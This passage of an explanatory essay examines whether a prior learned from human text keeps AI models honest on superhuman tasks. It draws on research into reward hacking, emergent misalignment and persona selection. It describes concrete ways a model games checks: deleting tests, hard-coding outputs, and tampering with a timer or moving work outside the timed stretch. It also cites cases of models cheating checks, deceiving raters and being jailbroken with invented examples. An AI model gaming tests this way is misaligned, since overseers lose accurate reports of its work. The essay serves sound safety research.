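# Whether a prior learned from human text constrains AI behavior on superhuman tasks

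## The objection and the view it attacks

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of mostly human writing. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant or an agent, largely by rewarding some outputs more than others.

The order of these phases gives one reason for optimism about AI safety. Human writing contains many examples of people doing what others asked of them, so a model that predicts such writing well can already produce good conduct, and reward only has to bring it out. The objection is that human writing contains no examples of people performing tasks beyond human ability. On those tasks, pretraining would leave nothing for reward to bring out, and the model would learn whatever scores well, whether or not anyone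 wanted it.

### From predicting text to earning reward

During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the piece that actually followed becomes a little more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model, which researchers call a base model, can continue almost any document in its style. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the default character of chat models, describes this as an ability to play different characters by predicting what each might say.

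Nothing in this procedure favors good characters over bad ones. A base model continues a text in the same manner, whether it is a careful proof or a fraudulent email. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* points out that models that imitate their training data better also imitate its undesirable behavior better. Mirella Lapata gives an example in a 2025 lecture at the University of Edinburgh. Her prompt states that it is unethical for hiring decisions to depend on gender, then leads up to a choice of chief executive between Amy and Adam. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, completes it with "Adam", while the human answer on her slide begins with "neither".

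Post-training changes which outputs the model favours. Developers usually begin by training the model further on example conversations that people have written or selected. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output receives a score called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. According to BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, scoring by human approval starts with contractors, who rank the model's answers, grade them or flag inappropriate content. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these judgments so that it can score new answers roughly as a contractor would. The original model then answers randomly selected prompts, and developers train it to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In programming and mathematics, automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests,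 can replace the contractors.

Both kinds of score measure something that usually goes along with what people want, so a model can score well without achieving it. Calvin University's *Training Pipeline*, a set of course slides, gives the standard examples: a model rewarded for passing tests can delete the tests or write the expected outputs directly into the program. Researchers call this reward hacking. To limit drift during training, developers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it had before reinforcement learning began.

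In statistics, a "prior" is the set of probabilities someone holds before seeing new evidence. For a language model, it means the base model's probabilities, before any reward has changed them. These can be probabilities of particular outputs, such as how likely the base model is to write a certain program in a given situation. They can also be probabilities of the kinds of author behind the text, such as how likely it is that the writer is a conscientious engineer or a cheat.

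### Why a little approval might be enough

A single rating carries very little information, such as that one answer is better than another or that an answer deserves four points out of five. Such ratings could not teach a model to give honest, competent help from scratch, because countless strange behaviors would earn the same ratings. According to the view under attack, they don't have to, because the base model already considers ordinary helpful work far more likely than the strange alternatives. On this view, ratings only have to make that work more likely than the lazy, rude and false text that human writing also contains.

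Some arithmetic shows why this might succeed. When developers train with a KL penalty, the ideal end point of the training multiplies the base model's probability for each output by a factor that depends only on that output's reward:

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β is the weight of the penalty, and ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one. Suppose a base model asked to fix a bug writes an honest fix one time in ten and a program that merely fools the tests one time in a thousand. Both pass the tests and earn the same reward, so both probabilities grow by the same factor. The honest fix stays a hundred times as likely as the trick, and that ratio comes entirely from the prior.

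By the same formula, the prior stops protecting against the trick if the trick gets more reward than the honest fix and β is small enough. The trick's factor is then large enough to outweigh any fixed advantage the prior gives the honest fix.

Several findings fit the optimistic view. Lapata estimates that instruction tuning, which trains a model on written instructions paired with suitable answers, typically costs under 1% of the total training budget. We would expect this if the base model already had most of the needed behavior, though the figure leaves out reinforcement learning, and even a small phase of training can change behavior considerably. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) note in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that OpenAI trained its assistant InstructGPT to follow instructions in English and found that it also followed them in French. They take this to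 suggest that the model had learned some representation of obedience that holds across languages. The model presumably learned the connection to French in pretraining.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers more direct evidence. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait, and researchers can strengthen the trait in the model's text by pushing the activity along that direction. These directions were present in the language model OLMo-3 within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and in another model, Apertus, at the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through. They kept most of their power to steer the models after post-training, though it changed how the traits were expressed. So the models had representations of these traits long before post-training began. However, the study covers only four traits,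 and a usable direction for honesty, for example, would not show that honesty governs what a model does on a hard task.

The view is even stronger if approval selects a character rather than a list of separate answers, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model*. A character has habits that extend to situations no rater saw. We would expect an engineer who never fakes a small result to be reluctant to fake a large one. But according to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), post-training may assemble the assistant from fragments of many speakers in the text. In that case, its values depend on what those fragments contain, and may include some that nobody intended.

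Some people trust the prior so much that they would rather not train on approval at all. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an early-2023 post by Paul Christiano, defends his work on approval training at OpenAI. One commenter on the post argued that a language model is safe insofar as a "world prior" learned from real text weights its outputs, and that approval training distorts this prior in ways nobody can foresee. Christiano replied that he could not see what safety property a predictor of internet text has that a predictor of human demonstrators lacks. He did grant one worry, that a model trained on approval will likely try to get high ratings by whatever means work.

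### The objection in four premises

The objection takes that worry and combines it with a claim about what human text leaves out. Its premises are these:

1. Human text shows intended behavior only on tasks that humans can do.
2. On superhuman tasks, therefore, the base model has no human-like prior in favor of intended behavior, and approval has nothing to select from.
3. Where the prior does not favor intended behavior, optimization pressure alone decides which behavior training reinforces.
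4. On superhuman tasks approval and intent come apart, so that the behavior with the highest score differs from the behavior people wanted.

The conclusion is that the prior gives no reason to expect intended behavior on superhuman tasks.

On superhuman tasks, the head start in the bug-fixing example disappears or reverses. Suppose the honest solution starts with a probability of one in a billion, because nothing like it ever occurred in text, while a trick that earns a high score without solving the task still starts at one in a thousand. If training rewards both equally, the trick remains a million times as likely as the honest solution.

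This conclusion removes one reason to be confident that models will behave well, but other reasons might remain, so it does not imply that models will misbehave. If reward matched people's intent perfectly, a model shaped by reward alone would do what they wanted even without a prior, so the danger comes from differences between what people approve of and what they intend.

The most doubtful step is the inference from missing examples to a missing prior. A language model regularly gives sensible probabilities to sentences it has never seen, based on patterns in sentences it has. We can't determine by counting examples whether a model that has read about honest work on ordinary tasks will give a high probability to honest work on an extraordinary one, because that depends on how the model generalizes. The word "alone" also makes the third premise a strong claim. Even on an unprecedented task,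 a model starts with habits from training on easier tasks, and these affect what it tries first.

### Speeding up training code

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, describes a test that makes the dispute concrete. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives each new model it releases some code that trains a small AI system. The model must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x over the starting code. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

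These are Anthropic's own figures. The company warns that the size of the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code left, and it warns against reading the multiple as a speedup of real-world training. It puts more weight on comparisons between successive models, and between a model and a skilled person on the same task. But the comparison with a person covers at most one working day of human effort, so it does not show how much a good team could speed up the code in a month.

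If no human could reach 52x, then no human text contains the finished program. The objection then applies in full, because the base model has no example of the wanted result to imitate.

Yet human text contains a lot about the two ways to get a good time on such a test. An engineer can make the program faster, for instance by moving less data through memory, or rig the measurement by altering the function that reads the clock, moving work outside the timed stretch, or leaving out steps that the checks don't cover. In code reviews and arguments over benchmarks, programmers have explained at length why the first is a real speedup and the second is cheating. That distinction is the same at 4x and at 52x, so a base model could represent it quite precisely even if its training data contained no examples of the result.

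The same writing also describes the tricks. Slides that warn students about deleted tests also give a text predictor another description of how to delete them. An honest 52x speedup requires a long series of real discoveries, whereas tampering with the clock takes a few lines of code that many people have already written down. Checking that the program still computes the right results would not, by itself, expose the tampering. So a model's ability to represent the difference between honest and dishonest speedups doesn't determine which one training will reinforce.

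### Published arguments that come close

Several published arguments overlap with the four premises, but they differ on when the prior stops holding an AI to human behavior. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that an idealized imitator of humans cannot, in an unprecedented situation, rule out acts that humans would never take, and that reinforcement learning can exploit the probability left on those acts. Novelty is a broader condition than superhuman difficulty, since an unfamiliar situation may be an easy one. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, place the limit at human capability. They argue that a request for work beyond any conceivable human society leads a text predictor to predict an AI as the author. On that account, the prior still has content on superhuman tasks, but that content is about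 AIs.

Ngo and colleagues come closest to the premise that approval and intent diverge. Raters sometimes reward an answer because they hold a false belief, and a model that meets this often enough may learn to be convincing because that earns more reward than telling the truth. They expect evaluation to get harder as outputs come to include long documents, long-term predictions and code with hidden vulnerabilities. Their paper is mainly a conceptual argument, as they acknowledge, but it also cites a real case from 2017, in which researchers used human feedback to train a system to grab a ball with a claw. The system learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it looked to the raters as if it were grasping the ball. This task was not superhuman. The system also had no pretraining on human text, so the case shows what approval can reinforce without the relevant kind of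 prior.

In his post, Christiano treats human ability as the important threshold. He writes that almost all the arguments that approval training fails "kick in after human level", and that it is unclear how far after.

One recent experiment suggests that trouble can start earlier, on tasks people can solve. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports on language models that first learned from human examples and then trained on automatically checked results, with a KL penalty to keep them near what they had learned. On a coding task built around the number puzzle Countdown, the models cheated the check more than 96% of the time at every penalty weight tested, from zero to 0.01. Those penalties are light, and a heavier one might have reduced the cheating. The paper argues that the penalty acts on one small piece of text at a time, while the properties people care about belong to the whole output,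 so a dishonest program can stay close to the human examples piece by piece. The researchers' own method, which combines checked results with human demonstrations differently, reduced the cheating rate to 1%.

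## Which tasks are superhuman and how far human text covers them

The objection's first premise is that human text shows intended behavior only on tasks that humans can do. Whether this is true depends on which humans we mean and what counts as showing the behavior. A model that beats most people at tax law may be repeating what tax lawyers have written, and even one that beats every tax lawyer may be using their methods faster and with fewer mistakes.

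### Better than which human?

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, defines four senses of "superhuman" for a system that answers questions. In each sense, the system's mean squared error across all the questions must be no larger than a human benchmark, and only the benchmark differs.

An example shows the difference. Anna and Ben estimate the heights of two towers, which are 50 and 80 metres tall. Anna guesses 49 and 83, so her average squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. Ben guesses 55 and 79, so his is (25 + 1)/2 = 13.

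| Sense | Human benchmark | Error to match |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average of Anna's and Ben's errors | (5 + 13)/2 = 9 |
| Medium | The error of their averaged guesses, 52 and 81 | (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 |
| Strong | The best single person, Anna | 5 |
| Super-strong | The best person on each tower: Anna on the first, Ben on the second | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 |

A model with an error of 4 would beat both people but lose to the average of their guesses. Averaging works well here because Anna and Ben err in opposite directions. If both had guessed too high, with errors the same size as before, their average would have an error of 6.5, which is worse than Anna's or the model's.

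The objection depends on the super-strong sense, because a model that beats Anna and Ben overall may still be giving answers that one of them could have written down.

Whether a model counts as superhuman depends on which humans it is compared with, as a 2025 competition at MIT shows. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, gave eight teams of strong mathematics students and specialists 23 problems from its FrontierMath benchmark. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average team solved 19% in four and a half hours and the best teams about 26%. OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models have long since overtaken, solved 22%. Together, the teams solved 35% of the problems, including every one that the model solved. This combined figure favors the humans, because it allows them up to eight attempts at each problem and the model only one.

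### Five ways for an imitator to get ahead

Cunningham finds five ways in which a system that only learns to predict people's answers can do better than those people.

The simplest way for a model to outperform the people whose writing it imitates is to average out their mistakes. People make different mistakes on the same question, and a model that always gives the typical answer avoids many of them. A model can also combine what different specialists know. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the likely answer will sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects. This works only where knowledgeable people do most of the writing. They often don't on conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, and Cunningham expects imitation to give poor answers there.

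Interpolation can produce an answer that nobody had. In a numerical version of Cunningham's algebraic example, there are three hidden numbers, 5, 3 and 2. One person knows that they add up to 10, and that subtracting the second number instead of adding it gives 4, so she can work out that the second number is 3. Another person knows the total, and that subtracting the third number instead gives 6, so he can work out that the third number is 2. Neither can tell what you get by subtracting both numbers from the first, but a model that has learned from both records can work out that 5 − 3 − 2 = 0. The example assumes that both people wrote down only what they had observed. Cunningham conjectures that if they had also written down guesses about everything else, the model would learn the average of their beliefs and do worse than either person on the questions that person had studied.

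The fourth way is to start from better assumptions about the world. Text contains records of events as well as opinions about them, and a model might pick up a regularity in astronomical records that no astronomer has noticed. Whether its answer reflected that regularity would depend on the wording of the prompt. The model would answer a question about where Venus will be on June 16 as an astronomer would, mistakes included, but if given the first words of an observation record for that date, it would continue with the better prediction.

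The last way uses tacit knowledge, which people can apply but can't explain. Many of us can recognize a persuasive argument or a beautiful picture but can't produce one. A model that predicts such judgments accurately can search for whatever people would judge best. Training on human approval does roughly this. Cunningham cites Stiennon and colleagues, whose raters preferred the summaries of a model trained on approval to human-written ones 70% of the time. He adds that the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted. A model trained this way optimizes for what people like instead of imitating what they write, so the worries about optimization apply in full.

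Cunningham argues that averaging and specialization are enough for the first three senses of "superhuman", but that the super-strong sense needs one of the other routes. As of 2023, he had found no clear example of a question that a language model could answer reliably but no human could.

### Imitation in chess and in an artificial world

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the averaging route on chess. They trained three small models on games drawn from about a billion on the website Lichess, using games by players rated up to 1000 for one model, up to 1300 for another and up to 1500 for the third. The training data gave each game as a string of moves with its outcome, and didn't include the rules of chess or the players' ratings. The researchers then rated the models from a few hundred games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength.

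The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did no better than those players.

The improvement depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks among its options. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move about as often as the people in its data would, including blunders. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their idealized setting such a model can't outperform the best player in its data, because its play is a mixture of all the players' moves. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always plays the move it assigns the highest probability, which amounts to taking a majority vote. Players blunder in different ways but often agree on the good move, so following the majority can produce better play than any one player's. Most of the gain came from relatively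 few positions.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but that a 1500 player is not like a 2000 player who does the same. In the positions they could compare, moves did vary less in the data that included stronger players. Voting can remove errors that differ from player to player, but it can't add understanding that all the players lack.

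A rating of 1500 is far below the best human players, so these models were superhuman only relative to the players in their training data. The researchers write that the effect is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond those of a human expert. It also gives little support to the premise, because the good moves were already in the human games, mixed with bad ones.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to two more routes. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs about fictional entities. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes, a small language model trained on their paragraphs answered over 80% of the questions correctly. Voting fails if experts share misconceptions. But the model could still do well if there were enough experts and each wrote mostly about what they knew, even when each knew 10%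 of the facts or less.

The third test used questions that no expert could answer, because each required two facts and no expert knew both. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model can learn to chain such facts if chaining is a simpler pattern than memorizing every combination. Of the three tests, this one is closest to what the objection is about, and success on it depends on how the model generalizes as well as on what the text contains.

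### Whether people can do a task and whether they can check it

The objection depends less on how far a model surpasses people than on whether people can recognize a good result. Approval can favor intended behavior only if raters, or a test they trust, can tell it from the alternatives. The objection also depends on how hard the individual steps are. A person could do any one of the calculations behind a weather forecast, but couldn't do all of them in time for the forecast to be useful.

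Recent results differ on all these points:

| Task | Had people done it? | Can people check the result? | Could people do the single steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A FrontierMath Tier 4 problem | Yes, its author had | Yes, against a known answer | Yes |
| An open Erdős conjecture | No | Yes, with a proof checker | Probably, though experts are still studying the proofs |
| Persuading strangers by text better than expert debaters | No | The change in attitudes, yes; the truth of the claims, not by the listener | Yes, but much more slowly |
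| Making training code 52 times as fast | Not as far as we know | The speed, yes; tampering, only in part | Probably |

People can do or check each of these tasks. Clear examples of tasks they can neither do nor check are scarce because, if nobody can tell whether a result is right, nobody can credibly report that an AI achieved it. Cunningham notes that when a benchmark takes human labels as the truth, a model that became more accurate than the labelers would appear to be making mistakes. So the objection is hardest to test on the tasks where it would matter most, such as giving advice whose consequences take decades to appear.

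### Mathematics

Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the company's flagship model that September, gives the model's Tier 4 score as 98%.

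Probably no mathematician could match that score alone, because the problems cover most major branches of the subject. But every problem has an author who knows the answer, so the model has not beaten the best human on any single problem. The score also calls for caution because OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems that Tier 4 then contained, as Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* discloses. However, the older model GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on those 28 than on the problems OpenAI had not seen, though the difference was not statistically significant.

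Problem authors can also compare a model's steps with their own. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* quotes several authors' reactions to solutions by earlier models. Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics, judged the solutions to his two problems valid but noted that they used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. The models got credit for the right answers while bypassing some of the mathematics he wanted to test. He could see this because he knew how a human would solve the problems.

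Open problems have no known solution for a model to copy. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, of which Epoch AI counts 652 as still unsolved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 conjectures from this collection, which Bloom picked for their difficulty and interest. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. With one attempt and a $300 budget per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra resolved two and the other models resolved none. Further attempts, many with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

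One of the five, from 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers between 1 and N in which no two different selections have the same sum. Erdős conjectured that N must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that N can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

No human text contained the disproof of the 1931 conjecture, but people's failure to find it in 95 years doesn't prove that they couldn't have. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may need only a small change to known methods that everyone had missed, and that experts can take a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. The mathematics they describe so far is recognizable. The 1931 conjecture's disproof uses linear algebra, and they call Astra's disproof of a conjecture about infinite graphs "elementary". The models also had access to 476,000 mathematics papers while they worked.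 Lean has verified that the proofs are correct, but human experts have yet to write them up with full details and context.

The checker also makes it very hard to earn credit without solving the problem, because it rejects proofs that redefine a term in the conjecture, assume the conclusion or prove a slightly different statement. Some other results are easy to check without Lean because the solution is a single object that is hard to find but easy to test. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he had found using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A forum post, *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, calls such results plausibly superhuman, since people can pose the question and verify the answer but had not found it.

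The First Proof contest gives some idea of how far models go beyond published steps, because it uses problems that mathematicians had solved without publishing the solutions. In the second round, all four AI systems failed to solve the same three of the ten problems. Johannes Schmitt, a member of one of the competing teams, told Nature that in some cases the systems seemed to lack "one more critical and unexpected idea" found in the human solution. That would be consistent with models mostly recombining what people have written, but three failures are too few to settle it.

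### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. One group was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. None of the 318 human persuaders had an estimated individual effect larger than the AI's average.

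In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by 21.3 pence. But five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

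The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limits also cut checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12, and groups that made more such claims were more persuasive. A well-informed person with enough time could presumably have written many of the AI's messages, but people couldn't write them during a live conversation.

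The researchers could measure the change in attitudes by comparing participants with a control group, but the participants were bad at judging the claims. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. If such people rated an AI on how convincing or informative it was, their ratings would do little to reward accuracy. An AI can therefore win approval without doing what people intended, even when every step is within human ability.

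Human text covers the standards for honest persuasion in detail. People have written about them since antiquity, and debaters even have a name, the Gish gallop, for making more claims than an opponent can answer. But these standards developed among people who all argued at roughly the same speed. They clearly forbid making up a statistic, though it is much less clear whether they forbid giving someone 37 true claims in 15 minutes.

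### Results, steps and aims

The first premise is nearly true by definition for finished results, with two small exceptions. Text can contain all the parts of an answer, as in the three-number example, and observation records can contain patterns that nobody has noticed. Work by AI systems is also starting to fill the gap. Epoch AI's *AI in math* finds that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Base models trained on these papers will learn from some results that no human reached alone.

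Human text covers the individual steps of superhuman tasks much better than it covers the whole tasks. It is full of lemmas, code optimizations and arguments about policy, and so far the record-breaking results seem to consist largely of such pieces. There are exceptions, such as some of the moves that AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, found by playing against itself. Even when text covers every step, the full sequence can still be unlikely. A base model that took the right step 99% of the time would get through a thousand steps without a mistake only about four times in 100,000.

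The premise is weakest for aims and standards of conduct. Erdős's conjecture has been a precise question since 1931, and the difference between proving a statement and assuming it was clear long before that. The difference between a real speedup and a rigged one was also clear. A base model has seen many examples of such aims and standards, even for tasks that nobody has managed to do.

Two things limit this. First, some aims become vague at the edge of human experience, as with the very fast persuader, and people would have to decide what they want before any text could show it. Second, a standard can guide approval only if the rater can tell whether the work meets it. Pantone noticed the shortcuts because he had solved the problems himself. A rater who could not have solved them would have seen only that the answers were right.

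## A prior over outputs and a prior over characters

According to the objection's second premise, a base model has no human-like prior favoring intended behavior on superhuman tasks, so there is no intended behavior for approval to select.

Taken literally, this claim is false. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and none of these is ever zero, so a language model gives every text some probability. A base model asked to make Anthropic's training code run 52 times as fast gives some probability to an honest version, some to a version that tampers with the clock, and some to text unrelated to the task.

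A tiny probability doesn't prove much either. Suppose the honest program is 2,000 pieces long and the model gives each correct piece a probability of 90%. The whole program then has a probability of less than one in 10⁹¹, but so would any particular email of the same length whose words were equally predictable. The relevant comparison is between the total probability of all the programs that count as honest and the total for all those that count as rigged.

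The serious version of the premise is that on superhuman tasks this comparison gives little evidence about which behavior people intended, or even favors the wrong one. Whether that is true depends on the meaning of "prior", which people use for the probabilities of outputs, the probabilities of the characters who might produce them, and the tendency of training to reuse what a network already contains.

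### Outputs, characters and reuse

A prior over outputs and a prior over characters are connected. If we think of a base model as guessing who is writing, the probability of an output is an average over the possible writers:

P(output) = sum over characters of P(character) × P(output, given that character)

The prior over outputs and the prior over characters can still favor different behavior. Suppose the base model, shown the training code, gives a 90% probability that the author is a conscientious engineer and 10% that the author games tests. The engineer never rigs a measurement, and she achieves a genuine 52x speedup only once in a billion tries. The gamer never achieves a genuine one but rigs the timer once in a hundred tries. The rigged program then has a probability of one in a thousand, and the honest one just under one in a billion. The prior over outputs therefore favors cheating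 by about a million to one, even though the prior over characters favors the honest engineer by nine to one.

How training changes these odds depends on what it rewards. If only a 52x result earns reward, almost every rewarded attempt comes from the gamer. Training that strengthened whichever character earned the reward would turn odds of nine to one for the engineer into about a million to one for the gamer. If a genuine 3x speedup also earns reward, and the engineer achieves it in half of her tries, more than four fifths of the rewarded attempts come from her, even if the gamer succeeds every time. A good prior over characters therefore helps little unless the honest character sometimes earns reward.

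Many different changes to a network would make it produce the rewarded answers, and the training algorithm reaches some of them more easily than others. Researchers call this an inductive bias, and it is distinct from the probability the network assigns to any text. After pretraining, a network already has machinery for imitating engineers. Reusing that machinery with a small adjustment may be easier for training to reach than new machinery for chasing reward, even if both would score equally well.

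### The persona selection model

The account Marks and colleagues published in February 2026 relies on both characters and reuse. They claim that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and AI systems, and that post-training then refines the model's picture of one of them, the Assistant. When somebody uses a chatbot, the model writes the Assistant's side of the conversation. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to several earlier writers and present their own contribution as naming it, collecting the evidence and working out the consequences.

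According to the fuller statement by Marks and colleagues, a base model implicitly holds many hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example, in which the Assistant gives answer y to input x, is evidence about these hypotheses. Training on the example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x, so we can predict the example's effect by asking what that character would be like.

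This rule can distinguish between answers that look equally good to a rater. Suppose a developer wants the Assistant to keep its instructions secret. The Assistant could say that it doesn't know them or that it can't reveal them. Both answers keep the secret, but the first is a lie. The persona selection model predicts that rewarding the lie would make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

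Training still leaves a range of possible Assistants, and the text of a conversation can shift the odds among them. This would explain why users can sometimes break a model's safety training by filling the prompt with invented examples in which the Assistant agrees to harmful requests. Enough examples would give the model strong evidence that this Assistant agrees to such requests.

The account also allows for new abilities. No character in the pretraining text knows the format Claude uses to call outside tools, so Claude has to learn it in post-training. Marks and colleagues describe this as the model learning that the Assistant knows the format. The model could presumably learn a superhuman ability in the same way, as a new fact about a character whose other traits stay the same. If so, the second premise is false, because the base model can have expectations about how a conscientious person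 would do superhuman work without having seen an example of such work.

Marks and colleagues give three reasons to expect that training will reuse characters. First, to predict text about people, a model must learn to simulate agents pursuing many kinds of goals in many circumstances, which gives it general machinery for pursuing goals. Second, this machinery is well suited to post-training, nearly all of which consists of conversations where the Assistant should act as a knowledgeable, decent person would. Third, deep learning probably tends to adapt existing machinery before building new machinery. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into different limbs in different vertebrates.

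The comparison makes reuse plausible but doesn't show how much of the original survives. A whale's flipper, for example, reuses the bones of a leg but no longer works for walking.

### What narrow training does to a character

The best-known evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave on a narrow kind of task makes it misbehave much more widely. As Marks and colleagues recount, Betley and colleagues trained a language model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. Afterwards, the model sometimes expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world.

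In one training example, a user asks for help with an app that collects patients' medical and insurance details, and supplies an incomplete program. The answer completes it with a line that passes the user's data to a function whose documentation warns against using it on untrusted data, but doesn't mention the danger. Marks estimates that about a sixth of the examples insert an unrequested command that gives everyone on the computer full access to a file.

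The persona selection model explains the result by the kind of person who would write such code. A person who slips security holes into a stranger's program is more likely than most to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic, so the training examples make those traits more likely in the Assistant. In a related experiment by the same group, a model trained to use archaic bird names also began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, and gave the number of US states as 38.

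One commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues objected that their account could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so if the model had stayed friendly, supporters could have said it had correctly inferred a careless author. The commenter wanted predictions made before the experiments. Marks replied that the examples were too blatant to look like ordinary carelessness, and that the right comparison is between the model's behavior before and after training.

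Some invented numbers make his reply easier to follow. Suppose one programmer in a thousand is malicious, and malicious programmers leave a security hole in half of their answers, while other programmers leave one in 2% of theirs. Seeing one insecure answer raises the probability that its programmer is malicious from 0.1% to 2.4%, which is still low but about 24 times higher than before.

Marks notes that broadly malicious behavior is still quite rare in these models, but the same arithmetic would predict otherwise if each answer counted as independent evidence. Three insecure answers would raise the probability of malice to 94%, and a long run of them would make it nearly certain. Perhaps the examples fit a careless programmer who leaves a security hole every time almost as well as they fit a malicious one, or perhaps training resembles this kind of reasoning only loosely.

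Inoculation prompting is a more demanding test because it changes what the examples imply about the author without changing the rewarded answers. Wichers and colleagues and Tan and colleagues studied this method, in which researchers train a model on the same insecure code but change the user's request to ask explicitly for insecure code. The resulting model does not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying teaches the child to bully.

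This matters for tasks where cheating is rewarded. If a model recognizes a rigged speedup as cheating, rewarding the speedup may teach the model that the Assistant is a cheat, and so change its behavior far beyond the task. The same would apply to reward hacking learned in a developer's ordinary training. *A Case for Model Persona Research*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives undetected reward hacking as an example of the weak oversight that worries the center's researchers. They study how malicious personas arise, and they consider personas an especially tractable way to influence how a model behaves in situations it wasn't trained on.

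Researchers have also looked for the change of character inside the network. Wang and colleagues, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. They compared models before and after narrow training and found several features associated with misaligned characters. One, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, most strongly controlled emergent misalignment, and its activity could predict whether a model would show it. Marks and colleagues add that the same feature responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, so the narrow training apparently strengthened a feature the model had already learned in pretraining.

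Wang and colleagues restored good behavior by training the misaligned model on just a few hundred harmless examples. This is encouraging for repairing such models, but it also suggests that a model's character is easy to change, and a long run of reinforcement learning on superhuman tasks might change it again.

A prompt can cause a similar shift without any training. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical facts about Hitler as questions and answers. After about ten facts, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its score for aligned behavior on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. When a reader objected that the model might just be playing along, the researchers agreed that this was largely role-play, but they still considered it a form of persona selection, different from the kind that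 training produces.

### How far a change of character spreads

If characters carry behavior from one task to another, we would like to know how much. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models on unsafe answers in one field, such as medicine. They used another language model to measure how often the trained models gave unsafe answers in that field and in others, such as home repairs. They repeated the experiment with excessively flattering legal or medical advice.

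They converted the rates with the function Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and fitted a straight line for each pair of fields:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the other field) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training field)

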